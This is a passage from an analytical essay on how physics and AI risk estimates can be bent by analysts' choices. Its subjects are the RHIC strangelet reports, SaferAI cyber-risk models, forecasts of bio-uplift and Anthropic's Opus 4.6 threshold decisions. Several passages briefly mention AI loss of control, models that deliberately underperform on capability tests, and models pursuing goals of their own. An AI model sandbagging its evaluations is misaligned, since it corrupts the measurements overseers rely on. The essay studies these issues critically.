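Kent then multiplied Dar's ten-year bound, 2 in 100 million, by six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound was not reassuring by itself. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". Multiplying probability by deaths is a standard way to compare risks, but because Dar's figure was an upper bound, the 120 was an upper bound rather than an estimate. Kent also compared the bound with British rules on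 nuclear waste, which he read as ruling out a chance of more than one in a million per year of killing about five people. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in 10^15 per year.

The supernova argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing in the collider's surroundings but decay in space before reaching a star. In their 2000 revision, Busza and colleagues accepted that unlikely assumptions of this kind would invalidate the bounds. They removed the reassuring descriptions, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and relied mainly on theory. By then, Brookhaven National Laboratory had told the public that there was no danger, in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999). According to Kent, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis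 of Busza and colleagues' first version, and the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero discussed the reports with colleagues. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero, 2001), he writes that most of these colleagues seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. He calls this a subjective impression and does not name them. He also believed that both groups had worked in good faith, and he was not himself seriously worried about the collider.

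The calculations show less sign of bias than the descriptions of them. Dar and colleagues exposed the weakness in the Moon argument, even though that argument was the most reassuring evidence available, and they made several deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The physicists leaned towards reassurance when they judged whether a bound was small enough. Even for this, Kent later suggested an innocent explanation, which is that the panel may have thought that ruling out a near-certain disaster also ruled out a small chance of one. If disaster at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the risk at the collider were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving.

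The episode gives little support to the claim that numeric limits distort estimates, because the physicists had no limit to meet. It better supports Kent's recommendation to fix a limit in advance, because they chose the word "comfortable" after seeing the result. It also shows the value of publishing numbers, since Kent could find the mistakes with simple arithmetic.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

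Even a careful and unbiased report can make a tiny risk look smaller than it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that disaster would still have only a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. Then:

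P(disaster) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) = about 1.001 × 10^-6

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The total would still be one in a million if the report had used 10^-40 instead of one in a billion. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

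A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. It did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument overlooked that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger risk, since Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of less than one in a trillion per year was lower than Dar's.

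The other unknown, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example falls to 2 in a billion, only twice the reported figure. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that its safety argument was flawed. To meet the limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. But the 0.1 percent they had assumed in their own one-in-a-billion example would meet the limit, so people who doubt a safety report can also affect the result through the assumptions they choose.

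A second argument for safety can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But a shared mistake about nuclear physics could defeat both. Analysts also cannot simply multiply the probabilities that two arguments give, as one eminent physicist proposed to Calogero. If a box holds one black and one white ball, theory and a long record of draws both put the chance of drawing black at a half, and multiplying the two would wrongly give a quarter.

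The formula also makes bias harder to diagnose. When an estimate is one in a billion, almost any mistake in the argument means that the real risk is higher, so honest and motivated errors both tend to make the estimate too low. Ord and colleagues expect motivated estimation on both sides, with advocates of an experiment wanting to find it safe and protesters wanting to find it dangerous.

### The Compton constant

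In 2025, Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "Compton constant" for AI, the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than they are. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it before they build such a system. The request is reasonable, but the name is a poor choice if nobody calculated Compton's figure.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A one in a thousand chance that a company's safety argument is flawed hardly matters if the company puts the risk at 10 percent, but it matters a great deal if the company has to meet a strict limit. Price suggests, as a very crude maximum for AI that could threaten humanity, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights. If a flaw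 would leave a 3 percent chance of extinction, the median AI expert's figure in the 2022 forecasting tournament, then a one in a thousand chance of a flaw means a risk of at least 3 in 100,000. That is 300 times Price's maximum, however low the estimate from the company's own risk model.

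## How much room AI risk models leave the analyst

An AI company that had to meet a numeric risk limit would need a risk model, which estimates the harm people might cause with its AI from what the AI can do. Several research groups have built such models, mostly for cyber-attacks. Analysts break a disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities, as they do for reactors, but most of the probabilities come from expert opinion instead of operating records.

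### An invented example

Suppose a regulator lets an AI model add at most 0.01 catastrophic attacks per year, or one per century. The analyst calculates:

added attacks per year = attempts per year × success rate without AI × (uplift factor − 1) × share of misuse that safeguards miss

An uplift factor of 2 means an attempt is twice as likely to succeed with the AI model's help, and subtracting 1 leaves only the increase. All the figures in this table are invented.

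| Term | First estimate | Revised estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 8.3 | 3 to 30 |
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 0.83% | 0.3% to 3% |
| Uplift factor minus 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.3 to 2 |
| Share of misuse that safeguards miss | 20% | 16.6% | 5% to 50% |
| Added attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 to 0.9 |

The first estimate is twice the limit. Lowering each of the four terms by 17 percent brings the result just under the limit. To pass by changing only one term, the analyst would have to halve it, which a reviewer would probably notice. Four small changes are easier to defend, since nobody has records that could distinguish 8.3 attempts a year from 10.

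The range in the last row overstates the uncertainty, because the four terms are unlikely to all be at the bottom or all at the top of their ranges. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the four errors are independent and lognormal, the result has a median of 0.011, a mean of 0.027 and a 90 percent range of about 0.001 to 0.1. An analyst who reports the median needs only a slight revision to pass, while one who reports the mean is at nearly three times the limit.

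But the errors may not be independent. If the world has more skilled attackers than the analyst thinks, they will probably make more attempts, succeed more often and get past more safeguards. A correlation of 0.3 between each pair of errors (on the logarithmic scale) leaves the median at 0.011 but raises the mean to about 0.06.

### Choosing which attacks to count

The most detailed published risk models of this kind come from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the organisation's six-step method to nine kinds of cyber-attack. They chose the scenarios, split each into factors, and estimated every factor for a world without AI. They then picked tests of AI ability, asked experts how each factor would change if an AI reached a given score, and combined the answers by computer simulation. They advise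 against using the exact results for decisions, so their work illustrates the choices an analyst faces rather than the size of the risk.

Murray and colleagues sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, which gave 560 combinations in their example. They kept nine, favoring attacks that had been common in the past and dropping unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid. The nine include phishing by amateurs, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and espionage by the most capable states.

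Their rules for choosing scenarios could bias the results in both directions. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the average increase across the nine is probably larger than across cybercrime as a whole. But preferring common attacks leaves out those that AI might make possible for the first time, and Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI agent using an AI-driven worm against self-driving cars. They think such attacks make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of ordinary losses, but a limit on catastrophes mostly concerns events that have not happened before. Murray and colleagues say that analysts would need a different approach altogether for attacks that nobody has imagined.

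To compare the results with a limit on total risk, an analyst also has to judge how much of the total the chosen scenarios cover. The total is twice the sum of nine scenarios if they cover half of the risk, and ten times the sum if they cover a tenth. SaferAI's researchers found that they had to define each scenario narrowly before anyone could estimate it, which makes it harder to judge how much of the total the scenarios cover.

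### How many steps are in the chain

Each of the nine risk models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They include the tactics a given attack requires, and the attack succeeds only if all of them succeed.

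When a model multiplies many probabilities, small errors in each can change the result a lot. If an attack needs all 14 tactics and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the attack succeeds 4 percent of the time. At 89 percent each, it succeeds 20 percent of the time. Few experts could say whether a particular tactic works 80 or 89 percent of the time, but the difference more than quadruples the estimated risk.

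The analyst also chooses how many steps to use, and Murray and colleagues give good reasons for using more or fewer. Narrow steps are easier to think about and to match with a test of AI ability. However, when an expert judges a whole stage, such as whether a state can break into a company, they can draw on how often states have succeeded by any means. Splitting the stage forces the analyst to list particular means, and some will be missing. Analysts often add a "leak" term, a small probability that the attacker succeeds in a way the risk model leaves out. SaferAI's researchers set theirs to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimate.

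Alternative routes raise the same problem. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe biological attacks and cyberattacks as kill chains, sequences of stages that an attacker must complete in order. They warn that some stages of a biological attack can be completed in several ways, so treating such a stage as a single obstacle makes the attack look harder than it is. If an attacker can try three independent ways through a stage and each has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent. Experts disagree about how many of the routes are real substitutes.

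Analysts must also decide which factors influence each other. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such questions. They found no agreement on which structure suits which AI risk, and say most current risk models assume independence without much justification. A risk model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. SaferAI's experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, which deals with part of the problem. But the risk models leave out the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier.

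*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. It aims to calculate the chance that a threat crosses a level regulators care about. SaferAI also uses such networks, but mainly to represent the steps of one attack, while the 2026 proposal covers the wider system, including defences. The broader network should capture dependence between variables better, but it needs many more numbers. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts would struggle to supply them accurately. An analyst with a preferred answer would also have many more places to make small changes.

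### A world without AI

Estimating how much risk AI adds requires a baseline, the risk without it. Baselines for cyberattacks are hard to measure because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often hide attacks. Murray and colleagues found that sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The FBI's figure is clearly too low for the world because it counts only losses reported to one agency, but the range around the larger figure is still tenfold. In a risk model that scales with the baseline, the added risk also varies tenfold.

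The problem will get worse as attackers adopt AI. SaferAI mostly used data from the previous two or three years, when AI models could do little to help hackers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, in May 2024. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become increasingly hard to observe. Analysts will then have to choose between old data about crime that has since changed and new data that already include AI's effects. Suppose that attacks cost $100 million a year before AI and $150 million now, partly because of AI, and that a new AI model would raise the cost to $200 million. The new model would double the cost relative to the old baseline but raise it by only a third relative to the recent one.

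### From test scores to probabilities

SaferAI's experts estimated how likely an attacker using an AI model would be to complete a particular step, given the hardest task the model can do. The tasks came from Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues found that the estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may mean that BountyBench is more relevant, or only that its tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. Either way, an analyst can change the result by choosing a different test. Neither test measures how well an AI model deceives people, but SaferAI had to use them for phishing as well.

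A test also stops being useful once AI models can do nearly all of it. The best models solved about 60 percent of Cybench in late 2025. By July 2026 they solved about 93 percent, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it. A company that kept using Cybench, with no change to its method, would get almost the same risk estimate for a much stronger model.

### Nine experts or five simulated ones

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that scenario alone required each expert to give 50 estimates, discuss them, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists.

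On the ransomware scenario, where Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. The differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and in some cases the human experts' estimates gave an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. An analyst could therefore lower the result far more by choosing the simulated experts than by making the four revisions in the invented example, and would have respectable reasons for the choice, such as cost and speed. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the simulated experts' lower estimates may make their totals too low. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate of how much an AI model would help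 attackers when it could do a harder task in addition to all the easier ones.

The human experts disagreed so much that the mean of their combined estimates lay above the middle half of the distribution, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Suppose that eight experts say AI will double a risk and a ninth says it will multiply it by 50. The arithmetic mean is 7.3, the geometric mean is 2.9 and the median is 2. SaferAI's simulation gives every expert equal weight, which corresponds to using the arithmetic mean. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* lists several established procedures for combining opinions, including the mathematician Roger Cooke's, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Under Cooke's method, the estimate would fall if the expert who said 50 did badly on those questions.

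Reviewers may catch large distortions. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but three cases is a small sample. A reviewer who catches only 40 percent of false figures would have a 6 percent chance of catching all three. The test also provides little evidence about small changes, such as replacing 20 percent with 16.6, for which the analyst wouldn't need to invent a reason.

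### Adding up the uncertainty

In the last step, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the range that an expert gave and multiplies the values together. The results form a distribution, from which the analyst can read a mean, a median or the chance of exceeding some amount.

The simulation produced a surprising result. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI models of late 2025 appeared to lower the total risk. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI would get in skilled attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This matters because of the formula SaferAI uses for quantities:

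mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely damage from an attack without AI is $10 million, with a range of $5 million to $100 million. The mean is $24 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $12 million but gives a range of only $8 million to $18 million, the mean falls to $12 million. The expert thinks AI makes a typical attack worse, but the calculated risk halves. An analyst could produce the same effect, honestly or not, by being more confident about the second estimate than the first.

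The formula also rules out anything above the highest value, although a few rare attacks may cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

### How far the choices move the result

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a company giving the public access to one of the strongest AI models of early 2026 would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage. They chose most of the inputs themselves, as an illustration, but they also report results for other values of some inputs. The last two rows below apply their low estimate of worldwide damage to their other results.

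| Assumptions | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| AI-assisted defences prevent 75% of the added damage from less skilled attackers | $30.7 billion |
| Worldwide damage is $100 billion, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Both changes | $6.1 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and they add up a year of mostly small ones. Still, every row is well above $1 billion. To get close to it, an analyst would have to make both changes and also treat the FBI's $16.6 billion as the damage for the whole world, which no competent reviewer should accept. Analysts have a lot of modelling freedom here, but not enough to bring an estimate that starts nearly 70 times too high under the threshold.

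An analyst can change the result much more easily if the company gives access only to customers it has checked. To stay under $1 billion, the company's safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access. An analyst who assumes 1 percent gets $0.7 billion, which is under the limit, and one who assumes 2 percent gets $1.4 billion, which is over it. Anterola and colleagues admit they have no source for their values, and say a proper estimate would need data on how often people pass identity checks with false papers, take over customers' accounts or trick the AI model into helping.

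Murray and colleagues conservatively leave safeguards out of their risk models, because determined attackers could still get around them. Adding a safeguard term would be a reasonable correction, and it could lower the estimate a hundredfold. The company would have most of the evidence for setting its value.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for the risk of sophisticated biological attacks because such attacks are too rare for anyone to have observed their frequency, success rate or damage. Others have asked experts to estimate the risk.

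*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong general records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, so a company that accepted the median estimates could meet such a limit only by claiming that its safeguards stop more than 99 percent of the added risk.

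Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a more detailed estimate. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, but all their forecasts were very uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if they were all reasoning from the same few facts.

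Researchers have checked two parts of this reasoning, and forecasters were wrong about both, in opposite directions. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specialists and forecasters expected AI to take until 2030 to reach certain dangerous abilities, but it reached some of them within months. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists on the laboratory test.

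They then overestimated how much AI would help people in a real laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with a randomized trial in which some participants could use AI and others only the internet:

| Share of participants who completed three core laboratory tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 7% |
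| With AI | 27% | 5% |

The forecast implies an uplift factor of 2.25, but the trial's result implies 0.7, meaning AI users did slightly worse. The difference was two percentage points and may be due to chance. After seeing the result, most forecasters only slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Analysts can now cite the trial if they want a low estimate, or the test of virology knowledge if they want a high one. The trial is better evidence about what people can do in a laboratory, but it used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

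### Risk compared with what

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline, which may be a world without AI or one that already has competitors' models. Anterola and colleagues quote company policies that use different baselines. OpenAI compares the biological help its model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind compares cyber help with what attackers could do "without generative AI". OpenAI also considers what its competitors do.

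Comparing with competitors makes sense for a single decision, because a company that withholds an AI model no better than one already available may prevent very little harm. It can also make a large risk disappear from the estimates. In the invented example, suppose that a competitor's AI model already has an uplift factor of 1.8 and that its safeguards also miss 20 percent of misuse. The analyst calculates the new AI model's addition as:

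10 × 1% × (2 − 1.8) × 20% = 0.004 attacks per year

This is well under the limit of 0.01, although the same AI model was at 0.02 when the baseline was a world without AI. If the competitor then releases an AI model with an uplift factor of 2, it can report that the model adds nothing.

The figure of 0.004 also depends on the easily missed assumption that the attackers who get past the new AI model's safeguards are the same ones who get past the competitor's. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently and attackers try both, 36 percent of them will get help from at least one AI model. The release then raises the total from 0.016 to 0.033 attacks per year. This increase of 0.017 is more than four times the analyst's figure and exceeds the limit.

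### What reactor analysts have and AI analysts don't

AI analysts lack the failure records that reactor analysts have for parts such as valves. They also have no blueprint that divides a model into parts with separate failure rates. Touzet and colleagues point out that engineers design a reactor from known principles, whereas developers build an AI model by adjusting billions of internal values until it performs well. Jackson and colleagues add that nuclear analysts can specify most of the ways a plant might fail, but that a general-purpose AI model can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to list every way it might fail. Each new version of a model can also change the probabilities, while a reactor design may stay in use for decades.

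AI analysts do have the advantage of being able to test the complete system repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute can have an AI model attempt the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network as many times as its budget allows, whereas nobody can put a reactor through ten real accidents to see how often its cooling works. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier AI models never did.

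Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent. With 200 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 18 to 23 percent.

But more attempts don't help if the test conditions are wrong. Anterola and colleagues note that performance on the simulated network improved by up to 59 percent when testers let AI models process ten times as much text, and showed no sign of levelling off. A tester who stops at the smaller amount gets a lower score without breaking any rule. An earlier report on Mythos Preview put its result at 3 in 10, half the later figure.

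Murray and colleagues consider this kind of error more important than any other input. If testers don't bring out an AI model's full ability, or if the model deliberately performs badly, its scores will be too low on every test. The probabilities that experts derive from those scores will then be too low in every scenario. This is like a common-cause failure, except that it affects the estimate instead of the safety equipment, and adding more scenarios or simulations doesn't reduce it.

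## Whether capability limits and expert judgement are harder to bend

Since estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the analyst's choices, a company could skip them and ask only what its model can do. Most frameworks already work this way. As the Frontier Model Forum describes them, a company first checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company checks whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it. A tester can watch a model complete a task but can't observe a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Someone still has to choose the task, how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, what score counts, and what to do when the result is unclear.

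Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a report, the *System Card* (2026), that shows these choices in unusual detail. The report explains why the company decided that the model had not reached two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CBRN-4, if it would substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches the second, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

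### A moved pass mark

In one test for CBRN-4, experts wrote out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some without. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and a marking scheme with 18 possible critical failures. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures among people using the model would be an important sign of growing ability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, so people using the model now have to make fewer mistakes before the result counts as that sign.

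Anthropic's reason for the change, after consulting experts, was that 1.8 better represents the obstacles people would meet when carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. That is plausible, because even one critical failure can make a protocol useless. The change also made no difference to this decision, since people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures and would have missed the old mark too. It would matter for a later model whose users averaged three. Anthropic does not say whether it moved the mark before or after seeing the results, so the change alone is not evidence of gaming.

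The length of the trial may have mattered more than the mark, because Anthropic gave people different amounts of time with each model:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

People did better with each extra day, so Opus 4.6 may have done worse than its predecessor only because its users had less time. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may explain some of the differences. A company that wanted a model to stay under a fixed capability limit could shorten the trial instead of changing the limit.

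In another trial, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to plan new biological workflows. Anthropic had stated beforehand that the model would reach the threshold only if it significantly improved people's results and at least some of them fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. A trial this small could easily miss a real danger. If ten people had the model and one in twenty such experts could succeed with it, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of the ten would succeed.

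### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on how testers run it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Opus 4.6 completed 55 percent at its lowest effort setting and 65 percent at its highest. The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, matters too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5 percent with a standard scaffold and 64.7 percent with OpenAI's own. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance.

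Anthropic makes some of these choices against its own interest. It runs its automated tests for dangerous abilities on several versions of a model, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score. On one virology task the highest score was 0.79 and the threshold was 0.8, and Anthropic treated the model as having reached it. This put little burden on the company, because reaching the threshold required protections that Anthropic had already applied to Opus 4.5.

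Opus 4.6 also did so well on the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it had crossed either threshold. A company can then build harder tests or rely on judgement, and for AI R&D-4 Anthropic relied mainly on judgement. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber-attacks, so Opus 4.6 crossed no limit there even though it solved almost every task in the hacking test Cybench and showed abilities that Anthropic had expected only later.

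### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic based its AI R&D-4 decision mainly on general impressions of Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of them believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later obtained the survey questions and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the survey result was much weaker than it sounded.

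The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would therefore have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 1 percent.

Five of the 16 participants originally chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participants thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

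Even without pressure, Anthropic had rechecked only the answers that pointed to danger, much as a reactor owner may reopen an analysis only when the estimate is too high. Some of the other 11 people may have misread the question too. If each of them had a one in ten chance of giving a higher answer after a similar conversation, the chance that at least one would have done so is:

1 − 0.9^11 = 69 percent

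METR also thought the survey's wording might have led people towards low answers. The title named the safety level in question, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted, based on its earlier experiments, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It added that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing any researcher, so even a well-designed survey on replacement would leave out part of the risk.

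METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly accepted the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had "broken down" and now relied on "vibes". The blogger also thought every other company's system was worse.

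Anthropic had little to gain from a low survey answer. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a level of security that the company already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report on that risk anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The survey's flaws are therefore weak evidence of motivated estimation, but stronger evidence that a company could easily get a convenient answer from its staff if a release depended on it.

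### Who decides, and who can change the rule

At Anthropic, specialist teams report on a model's abilities and another internal team criticizes the report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Most companies have promised less. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework describes a post similar to an executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who could veto a decision. A company can't easily break a promise that it "may consider" something, so it has less need to distort the evidence.

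Companies have not always settled doubtful cases in their own favour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show the models to be over a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. These cases don't show what the companies would have done if the only precaution had been to withhold the model.

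A company can also rewrite its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all updated their frameworks, and that such updates may change which risks are covered as understanding improves. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They object that without a record of each change and the reason for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from its commitments, though they don't conclude that the companies acted in bad faith.

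Sometimes a company compares a new model with an existing one instead of with a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This is a sensible shortcut if Anthropic assessed the stronger model properly. If it underestimated that model, the mistake carries over to every weaker model it clears by comparison.

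### The estimate behind the threshold

Anthropic still used risk estimates. The Opus 4.6 system card says the company used "quantitative risk modeling" and the opinions of outside experts to conclude that the model's biological uplift was below the threshold. It also says Anthropic's best estimates of how trial results translate into real danger come from a probabilistic model. But the card gives no probability in either passage. A reader can dispute whether 6.6 failures is a fair result, but not the calculation that connects the trials to a real attack.

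The same is true of the report that Anthropic wrote in case Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4. In it, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". That description could fit a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Two employees could agree on the wording even if their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and the company could change its estimate by as much while keeping the same wording.

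Removing the risk number therefore leaves the bias in place and makes it harder to see. Anthropic's virology mark was a number, so outsiders noticed when Anthropic relaxed it from 4.5 to 1.8. If the rule had been "few critical failures", Anthropic could have changed its interpretation without telling anyone, or without noticing. Deriving capability thresholds from a stated risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues propose, would at least show the missing step from risk to capability.

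A capability test still has an advantage over a risk estimate because somebody else can repeat it. An outside team with access to Opus 4.6 could rerun the virology trial with four days instead of three and see whether the number of failures falls.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed putting a number on capability itself. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using a measure called perplexity to compare developers' models and help set shared safety standards. The measure applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. Then:

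loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

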